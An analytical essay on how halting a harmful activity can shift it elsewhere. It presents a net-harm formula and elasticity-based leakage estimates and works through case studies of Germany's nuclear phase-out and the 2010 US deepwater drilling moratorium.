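# When stopping a dangerous activity moves it elsewhere: displacement and leakage from halts and pauses

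## How a halt can raise or lower total harm

A halt is any stop to an activity, whether temporary, like a pause or a moratorium, or permanent, like a ban or a phase-out. Governments, research funders and firms have halted nuclear power stations, offshore drilling, fisheries, experiments on dangerous pathogens and, in the last few years, some work on the most capable AI models. A halt directly ends the activity and the harm it was causing. But customers may still want the product, competitors can often supply it, and the people who did the work still know how to do it. Some of the activity may therefore start or grow elsewhere. This is displacement, which environmental economists call leakage.

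Stopping a dangerous activity can increase total harm, but only if the replacement is worse by enough to outweigh the part of the activity that nobody takes over. The usual objection, "if we stop, somebody else will do it", is not enough to show this. If somebody else does exactly the same thing in the same way, the halt leaves total harm unchanged.

### The net-harm test

Suppose a halt stops *q* units of an activity, each of which did harm *h₀*. Others replace a share *D* of those units, and each replacement unit does harm *h₁*. *D* is the displacement rate: 0 if nothing moves, 1 if everything does. The ratio *h₁/h₀* is the relative harm of the replacement. Without the halt, total harm would have been *q·h₀*. With it, total harm is *q·D·h₁*. Net harm is the second figure minus the first:

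net harm = *q*(*D·h₁* − *h₀*)

A negative result means the halt did some good. The result is positive, and the halt backfires, only if *D* × (*h₁/h₀*) exceeds 1.

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. A country closes plants that made 100 units a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and foreign plants make 50 of those units instead, so *D* is 0.5. If the foreign plants are as clean as the closed ones, harm falls from 100 to 50. Displacement has eaten half the benefit and done nothing worse. If the foreign plants do twice the harm per unit, the total is back at 100 and the closure was pointless. At three times the harm, the total rises to 150. The lower the displacement rate, the worse the replacement has to be before the halt backfires:

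| Displacement rate | Relative harm above which the halt backfires |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the replacement activity is equally harmful, a halt cannot raise total harm while *D* is below 1. Anyone who argues that a halt will backfire therefore needs to estimate both how much activity will move and how much more harmful it will be after it moves. Showing that rivals exist is not enough to estimate either.

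*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to oil. It writes the change in emissions from leaving one barrel in the ground as minus that barrel's emissions, plus the leakage rate times the emissions of the replacement oil. It also splits the result into two parts. In the notation above, net harm per unit is −*h₀*(1 − *D*) + (*h₁* − *h₀*)*D*. The first part is the gain from activity that ends without being replaced, and it never raises total harm. The second is the effect of swapping one supplier for another, which raises harm only if the new supplier is dirtier. If cleaner oil replaces dirty oil, emissions fall even when other producers replace every barrel. The relevant *h₁* is the average harm across the producers who expand, weighted by how strongly each responds, rather than the average across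 all rivals. A large, dirty producer with no room to grow therefore counts for little.

Relative harm can easily be below 1. The US Conservation Reserve Program takes cropland out of production to protect soil, and some farmers respond by ploughing other land. *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) cites a finding by Wu that new acreage replaced about 20 percent of the retired acres but cancelled only 9 to 14 percent of the environmental benefit. That implies a relative harm of roughly 0.45 to 0.7, presumably because the program had retired the more fragile land. The meaning of a leakage figure therefore depends on its units. Murray's slides for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, give an 84 percent displacement of federal timber cuts in the Pacific Northwest, but note that the figure is in timber, not carbon, so it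 estimates *D* without measuring the harm. Carbon economists usually state leakage in tons of CO₂, which already multiplies *D* by relative harm. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) can therefore describe backfire as a leakage rate above 1, where more than a ton appears abroad for each ton cut at home.

Judging whether a halt raises or lowers total harm requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the halt. The Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) notes that analysts have to estimate the counterfactual with models because no one can observe it. Prest and colleagues give the example of a well in New Mexico that stops producing. If a producer elsewhere in the world pumps an extra half barrel in response, no one can identify that half barrel as a response. Comparing production before and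 after the halt does not isolate its effect, because prices, technology and rivals' plans also change for other reasons. If the well was about to close anyway because it was unprofitable, ordering it shut changes nothing and displaces no production.

### When the replacement does a different kind of harm

Carbon is a simple case because a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted. With other activities, the replacement often harms different people or causes a different kind of harm. Whipple argued in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that when authorities ban a substance, users turn to something less desirable and in many cases more hazardous. One example was the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives may have been no safer and had been studied less.

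In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) turned such cases into a framework. The danger a regulator sets out to reduce is the target risk, and any danger the remedy brings with it is a countervailing risk. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, lists the framework's four types of countervailing risk. A risk offset undoes part of the gain against the original target. A risk substitution replaces one danger with another. A risk transfer moves the same danger to a different population, and a risk transformation changes both the danger and the population. Graham's chapter on US fuel-economy rules describes two of these types. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive more, and the rules made new cars more expensive, so owners kept their less efficient old ones longer. Both effects are offsets. There was also a serious substitution, because manufacturers met the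 standard partly with smaller cars, which Graham argued raised the risk of death in a crash.

Applying the net-harm test to a case like this requires measuring *h₀* and *h₁* in the same unit. Comparing deaths with deaths is manageable, but comparing deaths with lost species, or a likely small harm with an unlikely enormous one, requires a value judgement that data cannot settle. The framework also explains why regulators miss these effects. Countervailing risks tend to fall outside the agency's mandate, or on people outside its jurisdiction, who have no say in the decision.

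Both early sources are more careful about how common the problem is than people who quote them tend to be. Whipple thought that many, if not most, safety measures worked without a conspicuous shift of risk. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener wrote that he was listing examples to show the range of the phenomenon, not to vouch for each one, and that some of the claims were no doubt exaggerated. For injuries to workers who clean up toxic sites, for example, the right figure is the difference between their risk on that job and their risk in the job they would otherwise have had. Wiener was almost sure that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he conceded that it was hard to model what would have happened without it. These are informed impressions rather than counts, but they carry some weight because both writers were studying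 how regulation goes wrong.

### What sets the displacement rate

For goods traded in a market, the displacement rate depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. Elasticity measures this response. If a 1 percent rise in price leads sellers to supply 0.6 percent more, the supply elasticity is 0.6. If the same rise leads buyers to purchase 0.4 percent less, the demand elasticity is −0.4.

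Now let a small producer leave a competitive market of 1,000 units, taking 10 units (1 percent) with it. At the old price, buyers want more than the remaining producers offer, so the price climbs until the gap closes. It closes from both ends. With the elasticities just given, a price rise of 1 percent is enough: other producers add about 6 units and buyers give up about 4. Six of the 10 lost units have come back, so *D* is 0.6. The general rule follows from the same steps. If the price rises by *x* percent, other producers fill a part of the gap proportional to their supply elasticity times *x*, and buyers absorb a part proportional to the size of the demand elasticity times *x*. The *x* cancels, which leaves

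*D* = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)

With *D* at 0.6, the replacement has to be more than 1.67 times as harmful as the original before the halt backfires.

When the two elasticities are equal, half the activity comes back. *D* reaches 1 only if buyers will pay any price or rivals can expand without limit at the old price, and 0 only if rivals cannot expand or buyers stop buying at the slightest price increase. Prest and colleagues consider none of these extremes plausible for oil, and they specifically reject the claim of one-for-one replacement, a popular argument for domestic drilling, as contrary to basic theory. However, the formula's results are only as accurate as the elasticities used. For a hypothetical closure in the Alberta oil sands, the Ivey Energy Centre calculates 22.9 percent leakage but cites a study of a similar case that found 65 percent.

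Supply responds more over years than over months. The textbook chapter *Price Elasticity of Supply* uses the example of rented flats, which owners can build or convert from other buildings if they have long enough. A longer halt does not necessarily leak more, because buyers also adapt by changing equipment or habits, and leakage depends on the ratio between the two responses. Long-run elasticities are the right ones to use for a permanent halt, but they may mislead for a pause of a few months, since a rival who needs three years to build a plant will probably not start one to fill so short a gap.

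Leakage also depends on the size of the halt. Murray and colleagues extend the formula to a halt that removes a sizeable part of supply. In their example, both elasticities have size 1, the protected forest had supplied a tenth as much timber as all the others, and the forests hold equal carbon per unit of harvest. Leakage is 47 percent, compared with 50 percent under the simple formula. If the protected forest had supplied as much as all the others together, leakage would be 33 percent. Smaller halts leak less in total but more in proportion to their size, contrary to the common idea that a small project can ignore leakage. When hardly any producers are outside the halt, leakage approaches zero because almost nobody remains to respond. This is why a coordinated halt, which binds all or nearly all of those able to carry on, leaks a smaller share than a one-sided halt by a firm or country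 that binds none of its rivals.

In some systems a rule fixes the displacement rate, and elasticities matter little. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, the authorities issue a set number of emission permits, which firms trade. If one country inside the scheme closes its coal plants, other firms can use the permits those plants would have used. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) calls this the waterbed effect and puts it at 100 percent for a fixed cap, as in the European scheme before 2018. Under a carbon tax without a cap, it is zero. Similarly, an algorithm sets how many bitcoins the network issues, so a ban on miners in one country leaves the same number for miners elsewhere to collect.

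The best-known claim that leakage can exceed 1, or 100 percent, comes from research on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound only industrialized countries to cut emissions. The UN climate panel's fourth assessment (IPCC 2007) gives two model estimates close to 11 percent, with ranges of 5 to 15 and 6 to 17. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, got as much as 130 percent, enough for the treaty to raise world emissions. He replaced perfect competition with a few large firms that react to one another's moves and whose costs per unit fall as they grow, so a foreign rival that wins customers can produce more cheaply and win more. With other assumptions, the same model gave 25 percent. The IPCC thought the high figures unlikely in practice, because transport costs and local conditions favour local production and because governments tend to exempt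 the industries most likely to leave.

Later evidence tends to support the IPCC's position. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) reports that studies of individual firms under the European scheme find limited leakage or relocation, although some sectors look more exposed. This support is weaker than it seems. If governments shield the industries that can relocate, low leakage is partly due to that protection, and a halt without exemptions could cause more leakage. Babiker's result does establish a mechanism by which the simple formula can understate displacement in an industry with few firms and strong economies of scale.

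### Routes by which activity moves

The formula describes leakage that occurs when a price rise draws in other producers. Leakage also occurs when a country stops using a fuel instead of producing it, because world demand falls, the fuel gets cheaper, and users elsewhere burn more. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* points out that critics raise leakage mostly as an objection to limits on production, though limits on consumption also cause it. Cutting production and consumption by equal amounts leaves the price unchanged, which removes the cause of both kinds of leakage.

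Buyers may also switch to a different product, but the formula counts every unit they give up as harm avoided, so it overstates the benefit of a halt when the substitute is harmful too. Prest and colleagues add a term for this substitution. They expect it to stay small for oil, since an electric car causes roughly a quarter to a third of a petrol car's emissions per mile. In other markets, it could determine whether a halt raises or lowers total harm. In the earlier example, rivals replaced 6 of 10 units with an identical product. Suppose buyers replace 2 of the other 4 with a substitute three times as harmful. The replacements then do 12 units of harm, 6 from the rivals' product and 6 from the substitute, compared with 10 before the halt. The halt has backfired even though the rival producers were no worse than the one that left. To use the basic test here, *D* has to include the substitutes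 (0.8) and relative harm has to be the average across all the replacements (1.5).

Illegal supply raises both terms of the test, and official figures may miss the increase. The price of a banned product reflects the risk of prison, and its sellers cannot take disputes to court or submit to inspection. Wiener mentions drug prohibition, which may cause violence among suppliers. The legal product did not cause that violence, so an estimate that compares only the two products will understate the harm of illegal supply.

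Displacement happens faster when owners can ship their equipment abroad, because they don't need the years it takes a rival to build a plant or a reason to believe the halt will last. The IPCC estimated that energy-intensive industries whose products trade across borders accounted for 15 to 20 percent of industrialized countries' CO₂ emissions. Much of the rest comes from power generation, households and services, which are far harder to move. Halting an activity that is hard to move can still cause leakage through prices, but the equipment stays idle.

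The last route is personnel dispersal, the departure of skilled workers from a halted activity for other employers, countries or fields. No market formula captures it well, because knowledge, unlike oil, isn't used up. A scientist who teaches a technique to a new group still has it. In principle, one team's dispersal could lead to several new programmes and raise *D* above 1. But skilled people also change fields, retire, or find that they can do little without their old colleagues and instruments, so the effect differs from case to case.

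### What the test leaves out

The test compares two totals and ignores when the harm occurs. If a pause delays a danger by two years and people use that time to build defences, the pause has done some good even if all the activity eventually takes place. An expected halt can also bring harm forward. Resources for the Future describes the "green paradox", in which producers who expect weaker demand later speed up extraction now. A count that begins on the day of the halt leaves out that increase.

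A halt can also help or hinder learning about safety. Wiener uses the example of car airbags that protected adults but could kill children. Weakening the airbags would save children but protect adults less, while a "smart" airbag could protect both. A halt is worth more than the test implies if it gives engineers time to find a solution like the smart airbag, and less if it disbands the team that would have found one. Losing that team is a particular worry when the most careful operator stops, because the safety methods it was developing might have spread to everyone else.

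The formula also leaves out rivals who copy the halt. It assumes that rivals expand, as sellers do when the price rises. Governments and professional communities sometimes adopt the restriction themselves, in which case the halt removes more activity than it covered and the effective displacement rate is negative. Whether rivals copy a halt or exploit it depends on their particular motives, which are hard to infer from elasticities.

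Some harms do not add up unit by unit. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that it happens is 75 percent. Closing one laboratory lowers that to 50 percent, so stopping half the activity removes only a third of the risk. Multiplying units by harm per unit gives the wrong answer in this case. It also gives the wrong answer when the danger depends on who reaches some capability first. For a one-sided pause in AI, the test has to be based instead on catch-up time, which is how long the nearest rival needs to reach the point at which the leader stopped.

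## Nuclear shutdowns in Germany, Japan and the Tennessee Valley

When a government closes a nuclear power station, people keep using about as much electricity as before, so other power stations, often coal-fired ones, have to supply it. Coal smoke continually kills small numbers of people, whereas a reactor harms hardly anyone unless it has an accident. Closing reactors may therefore remove a small chance of a disaster but cause a steady number of deaths, which is one of the likelier ways for a halt to backfire.

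Economists have looked for this effect in three places. Germany began closing its reactors in March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japan halted its own reactors after the same accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned power company, shut down reactors in the 1980s for safety reasons. The German evidence is by far the most detailed, and it shows how much the answer depends on analysts' choices that data cannot settle.

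### What Germany closed

Germany opened its first nuclear stations in the 1960s and its last reactor in 1989. Before 2011, nuclear power produced about a quarter of the country's electricity. It had been controversial since the 1970s, and more so after 1986, when fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later delayed the final closures until the 2030s.

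In the days and weeks after the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested. On 15 March the government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, officially for testing, and by May it had returned to a plan to close all 17 by 2022. The eight never reopened. Their closure removed 8.4 gigawatts, nearly 5 percent of Germany's total generating capacity. Three more reactors closed in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and the other six have closed since.

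The sudden decision makes it easier for researchers to identify the effects of the closures. Companies usually close a plant because it is losing money, but the German reactors were cheap to run and nothing about them had changed. Politicians closed them because of the Fukushima accident, so the changes that followed on the German grid were probably a result of the closures.

### What replaced the reactors

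*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) first compares the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011, matching hours with the same net demand, which is electricity demand minus the supply from wind, solar and other renewables. In an average hour after the closures, nuclear plants produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less, while hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 more and gas plants about 2 more. Plants burning lignite, a soft and especially dirty coal, added about 1 gigawatt-hour when demand was low.

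That comparison works for the first year but gets worse over time. Coal became cheaper between 2011 and 2015 while gas became more expensive, so coal plants would have run more even with every reactor open. Companies also knew about the later closures in advance and could prepare for them. The hourly totals do not show which coal plants increased their output. This matters because plants that burn the same fuel can differ greatly in how much they pollute and how many people live nearby. Records of individual plants' hourly output begin only in 2015.

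Jarvis and colleagues dealt with these problems by using machine learning to build the counterfactual. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly observations of individual plants. The model predicted what share of its capacity each plant used, from inputs that included net demand, the weather, the plant's cost of producing one more unit of electricity, the capacity available at other plants, and fixed features such as fuel and location. They treated each border connection as another plant, with negative output when Germany exported. Because the input data go back to 2010, the model could also estimate each plant's output for the years before the plant records begin.

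They then ran the model twice. The first run used actual net demand. For the second, they assumed that the closed reactors had stayed open and run at 80 percent of capacity, subtracted that output from net demand, and used the model to predict how much less the other plants would have produced. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

On average the phase-out removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, 38 percent of what the reactors would have produced. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite. Germany exported more electricity than it imported throughout the period, so net imports rose largely because it sold less abroad, and its neighbours had to generate more for themselves.

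When tested on data held back from training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly operation and 93 percent of the variation in their annual averages, which matter more here. The estimates have no standard errors, because statisticians have no accepted way to calculate them for this kind of prediction.

The study, however, assumes a displacement rate of about 1 and estimates only where the replacement power came from. Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, the dissertation in which he reworked the study, reports that the model's median predictions accounted for only about 40 of the roughly 50 terawatt-hours lost each year. He therefore moved a few percentiles away from the median until replacement matched the loss. This correction is sensible because supply on a grid has to equal demand at every moment, and German households barely react to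 wholesale prices, which make up only about a quarter of their bills.

Some of the companies that lost reactors gained from the fossil generation that replaced them. The four firms that owned the nuclear plants also owned many fossil plants in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. According to the working paper, profits rose by 17 percent at lignite plants and 64 percent at hard coal plants. These gains may have softened the firms' opposition to the shutdowns.

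### From electricity to deaths and money

To estimate deaths, Jarvis and colleagues calculated how much extra fuel each plant burned and multiplied it by that plant's reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates. Emissions of each pollutant rose by about 12 percent. For the health effects they relied mainly on *Last Gasp*, a 2018 report by the campaign group Europe Beyond Coal, which estimates the damage caused by pollution from each of about 400 large coal plants. The report covered only around a tenth of the plants in their data, so they gave each of the others the damage rate of the nearest plant it covered. They estimated just over 1,100 additional deaths a year, about four-fifths of them from hard coal.

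Jarvis and colleagues also made an estimate that does not depend on the campaign group's figures. They measured how pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose and fell with each plant's output, then applied results from ESCAPE, a project that pooled 22 European health studies with more than 350,000 participants. In ESCAPE, mortality was 7 percent higher for every additional 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. This method put the damage from deaths at $4.3 billion a year, about half the $8.7 billion from their other method. They call the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates their agreement. Part of the gap arises because the lower estimate counts only people living within 20 km of a plant, and coal smoke travels much further.

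Both figures also leave people out. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that the 1,100 deaths include only residents of Germany. The researchers also did not count pollution from the foreign plants that replaced the electricity Germany no longer exported. If those plants burned coal, some of the displaced harm fell on people in neighbouring countries.

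The $8.7 billion comes from multiplying the deaths by $7.9 million, an estimate of the value of a statistical life in Germany. Economists derive such values from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $79 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7.9 million to prevent one expected death. Non-fatal illness added $0.2 billion a year. The phase-out also raised CO₂ emissions by 36.3 million tons a year, which at $50 a ton adds $1.8 billion, and replacing cheap nuclear output cost $1.6 billion. Subtracting $0.2 billion for the accident and waste risks that Germany avoided gives the working paper's total of $12.2 billion a year.

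### Why the estimate fell

The peer-reviewed version appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* as *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and co-authors, 2022). It puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. Jarvis's dissertation, written between the two, shows what had changed by 2020, and the journal version presumably kept most of it:

| | Working paper, 2019 | Dissertation, 2020 |
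|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2010–2017 | 2010–2019 |
| Extra output from hard coal | 28.5 TWh a year | 17.1 TWh a year |
| Extra wind and solar credited to the phase-out | none | 15 TWh a year |
| Extra deaths | 1,100 a year | 700 a year |
| Value of a statistical life | $7.9 million | €2.56 million |
| Extra CO₂ | 36.3 million tons, valued at $1.8 billion | 22.7 million tons, left out of the total |
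| Total cost | $12.2 billion a year | about €3 billion a year |

The estimated number of deaths fell by about a third and the estimated cost by roughly 70 percent. Most of the drop in cost comes from the lower value placed on a life, which Jarvis took from the same campaign report as the health damages. The working paper valued a life at about €6.7 million, which puts the cost of 1,100 deaths at €7.4 billion. Using only the lower value reduces that to €2.8 billion, while using only the lower count of 700 deaths reduces it to €4.7 billion. Jarvis's range under alternative assumptions about health and renewables is €1.4 to €8.7 billion. The working paper's total is above that range, though this doesn't quite refute it.

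Jarvis drops the carbon cost, about €1.1 billion a year, for a different reason. Under the European emissions trading scheme, extra emissions in Germany force cuts elsewhere, which is the waterbed effect in reverse. This reasoning is sound only up to 2018, while the cap was fixed, so some carbon cost probably belongs in the last two years. The same argument affects the estimate of deaths. If another European plant burned less coal because permits were scarce, people living near it breathed cleaner air, and neither version of the study counts this benefit.

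Jarvis also used more realistic reactor costs in the dissertation. The working paper used a running cost of about $10 per megawatt-hour. Jarvis raised this to about €30 by including fixed costs, and added the investment of roughly €500 million per reactor that a longer life would have required. Closing reactors saves this money, so the corrections lower the estimated cost of the phase-out. Jarvis still estimated that the phase-out raised the cost of producing Germany's electricity by €1.2 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution add €1.8 billion, which brings the central estimate to €3 billion.

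### Weighing steady deaths against a rare disaster

The phase-out's main benefit is avoiding a nuclear accident that might never have happened. Estimates in the literature of the combined cost of accident risk and waste storage range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. Jarvis and colleagues used $3. Raising this to $30 increased the benefit of the phase-out from $0.2 billion to about $2 billion a year. Separately, using a value of life of only $3 million lowered the total cost to $6.4 billion. They wrote that even the two changes together did not reverse the result.

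The later figures leave less room for error about reactor risk. The extra deaths in the dissertation come to about €32 for every megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity lost, while the reactors' own expected harm was €1 to €4. With a displacement rate of about 1, relative harm is between 8 and 32, far above the level at which a halt backfires. If the reactors' harm was really €30, the ratio is close to 1 and the phase-out roughly breaks even on harm, though not on the cost of electricity. Valuing a life at €6.7 million instead of €2.56 million raises that ratio to nearly 3. So if reactor risk was underestimated tenfold, the conclusion that Germany made itself worse off still holds at the higher value of life but barely holds at the lower one.

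The researchers also calculated how high the accident risk would have to be to justify the policy. They assumed that without the phase-out the reactors would have closed ten years later, in 2032. At $12 billion a year, the policy costs about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of Fukushima's eventual cost is $750 billion. For the phase-out to be worthwhile, the chance of one such accident in Germany during those 21 years would have to be about 1 in 3.

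They compare this with work by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated a 50 percent chance of at least one accident as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors in 2011. If its reactors were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years is between 0.4 and 1 percent. Using a cost of €3 billion a year instead of $12 billion lowers the break-even chance from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 10, which is still at least ten times the estimated chance. An accident that cost ten times the highest Fukushima estimate would close the gap.

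These sums are useful, but they treat a frequent small harm and a rare large one as if both could be estimated equally well. Air pollution kills enough people for researchers to measure its effect in many populations, and they disagree by about a factor of two. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that the record consists of a handful of events at different kinds of plants. The estimate above spans a factor of 2.5, even without accounting for whether German reactors were safer than average, as Jarvis and colleagues think they almost certainly were. If Germany had kept its reactors and had no accident by 2032, researchers would have learned little about the risk, because that outcome would be likely whether the true chance of an accident was 1 percent or 10 percent.

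Multiplying probability by damage treats 1,000 deaths every year and a 1 percent chance each year of 100,000 deaths as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, because a disaster on that scale also empties towns and overwhelms hospitals, and a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid it. Jarvis and colleagues accept this but object to the size of the premium. Their objection has force, because on their original figures Germany was paying at least thirty times the expected loss. On the later figures it was paying at least ten times, which is still a lot, although people do buy insurance at poor odds when they could not bear the loss.

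The two estimates also measure different kinds of harm. The accident figure is largely public spending in Japan, while the pollution figure is mostly the monetary value assigned to deaths. Assigning a higher value to each life therefore greatly increases the estimated harm from coal but barely changes the accident estimate. A more careful comparison would also put a monetary value on the deaths, illness and disrupted lives caused by a large evacuation.

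In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) attributes this partly to nuclear risk being more visible than the risk from coal. A reactor accident has an obvious cause, and many Germans remember being afraid after Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from heart disease to a particular coal plant. This difference probably explains much of the support, but it does not show that supporters were wrong about the risk. Someone who knew all the figures above might still choose the phase-out if they cared a great deal about avoiding the worst case.

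### Spare coal plants and new wind farms

The German result depended heavily on which power stations could produce more. Wind and solar plants already run whenever the weather allows, so they cannot increase output when a reactor closes, and the remaining nuclear plants already ran most of the time. That left plants that burn fuel, and Germany had many coal plants running below full capacity. The same halt would have done less harm if the idle plants had been cheap gas plants instead. Burning gas releases about 40 percent less CO₂ than burning hard coal for the same heat, and coal accounted for over 90 percent of the pollution in the German data.

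The Tennessee Valley closures were far smaller than Germany's but seem to have had similar effects. Edson Severnini's 2017 paper in *Nature Energy* links them to more coal burning and lower birth weight. Newborns have been exposed to pollution for only months, so harm to them is easier to match to the timing of a shutdown than harm to adults. The case suggests that the German finding is not peculiar to Germany, but the Tennessee Valley also had coal plants ready to replace the lost nuclear power. It therefore provides little evidence about grids that run on hydropower or gas.

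*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* defends the phase-out, arguing that closing the reactors substantially sped up investment in renewables after 2011, which made the technology cheaper and helped it spread worldwide. Taking these effects into account, it concludes that the claim that the phase-out raised carbon emissions "does not seem valid".

Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, and after the phase-out decision the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent. But Germany had already been planning a large expansion, so only the growth caused by the phase-out counts as a replacement for nuclear power. The best available indication of that growth is the higher target, which required about 30 more terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade. When Jarvis and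 colleagues credited this extra electricity to the phase-out, their estimate of the phase-out's cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. The dissertation makes the same adjustment in its central estimate and still finds 700 deaths a year.

Renewables could have covered the whole loss only if the phase-out had caused almost four times as much new wind and solar output as the dissertation assumes. This is hard to believe, partly because German subsidies guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price whether or not the reactors closed. Jarvis tested a scenario with twice the extra renewables, and in its later years some coal plants produced less than they would have without the phase-out. But coal output jumped in March 2011 and wind farms take years to build, so turbines that started up in 2018 could not have prevented deaths from pollution in 2012.

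The effect on the worldwide cost of renewables is the strongest part of the defenders' argument and also the hardest to check. Even a small drop in the cost of a technology that the whole world later adopts could offset the emissions from a good deal of German coal. But the size of this benefit depends on how much the phase-out itself, rather than the German subsidies that existed before it, lowered the price of solar panels and turbines.

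The date of a closure matters if the replacement gets cleaner over time. *Nuclear phase-out* summarizes simulations by Knopf and colleagues in which an exit in 2015 instead of 2020 or 2022 added 64 million tons of CO₂, while keeping the plants until 2038 avoided 45 to 70 million tons. Germany closed its oldest reactors first, and did so immediately, when it had the fewest renewables to replace them.

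In a newer preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) used hourly generation data to study the completed phase-out. They concluded that without it, Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths, nearly 55,900 severe illnesses and greenhouse gases equivalent to 230 million tons of CO₂. They also estimated that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 percent of the country's electricity instead of the 46.9 percent reported for 2023. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its estimate averages about 480 deaths a year over the twelve years from 2011 to 2023, below the dissertation's 700 and less than half the working paper's 1,100.

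### Japan and the cost of using less

Almost all the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out came from air pollution. The phase-out raised wholesale electricity prices by an estimated 3.1 percent, according to the dissertation. Wholesale prices make up about a quarter of what a household pays, so bills would have risen by less than 1 percent even if companies had passed on the full increase.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied a different kind of harm from Japan's nuclear halt in a 2019 working paper, and the *Journal of Health Economics* published the peer-reviewed version in 2021. According to Jarvis and colleagues' summary of the working paper, closing the reactors raised electricity prices, people used less electricity, and deaths rose substantially during very cold weather. The likely reason is that some people heated their homes less. Pollution from the fuel that replaced nuclear power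 would be an additional harm.

This changes how to read a displacement rate below 1, because buyers who give up electricity can be harmed too, and in a cold house they can die. If a government closes reactors and little coal is burned in their place, it cannot conclude that the halt was safe until it knows who went without electricity and in what weather.

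## The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium and limits on oil production

Floating drilling rigs can sail to another ocean and start work again. When the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, opponents warned that the rigs would leave for Brazil or West Africa and stay there for years. Few left during the halt. About a third had gone within a year of its end, but new rigs replaced them, and by 2013 the Gulf had more rigs than before the halt.

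Oil production can also move without any rig leaving, because a limit on supply raises the world price, which encourages producers elsewhere to pump more. Economists have estimated this displacement for permanent production limits, which matter much more for the climate than a pause of a few months.

### What the government stopped

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling about 50 miles off Louisiana blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and the well leaked about 5 million barrels of oil over nearly three months. In late May the Department of the Interior suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Companies that serve the offshore industry sued, and on 22 June a federal court blocked the suspension. On 12 July the department issued a second suspension, which defined the forbidden work by type of equipment instead of water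 depth. It was due to last until 30 November, but the department ended it on 12 October.

The deepwater drilling moratorium was narrower than its name suggests. It affected 33 floating rigs, but the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil could continue to do so, and it did not cover shallow water. Crews in the middle of drilling a well had to continue to the next point where they could safely close it.

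*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several US agencies, gives three reasons for the halt. Regulators needed time to review safety practices and write new rules. They and the industry also had to work out how to contain a runaway well in deep water. The third reason was that the BP spill was using all the available response equipment, so nobody could have dealt properly with a second spill. This would have justified a short pause even if the other rigs were no more dangerous than people had believed before the BP spill.

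### Predictions of an exodus

In mid-2010, McCulley's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch* collected the industry's forecasts. Eric Smith of the Tulane Energy Institute thought the length of the halt hardly mattered. Owners rely on long contracts to finance ultra-deepwater rigs, which cost $500 to $600 million each. Oil companies in Brazil or West Africa would otherwise wait about three years for a new rig, so they would gladly sign a contract of three or four years for an idle one. Once the rigs were under contract abroad, he argued, the deepwater Gulf would be crippled for five or six years. The Gulf Economic Survival Team, a Louisiana group that campaigned against the halt, estimated that more than 20,000 jobs could disappear over 18 months if the idle rigs moved overseas.

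Matthew Beeby, an analyst at Global Hunter Securities, was less worried. Many new rigs were coming onto the market, so he expected owners to honour their existing agreements and try to keep their customers.

Beeby was right for the first few months. *Job Losses Over Drilling Ban Fail to Materialize* (Broder and Krauss, 2010) reported on 24 August that only two of the 33 rigs had left. The agencies, which also counted rigs mounted on platforms, found that 41 of 46 were still in the Gulf on 10 September.

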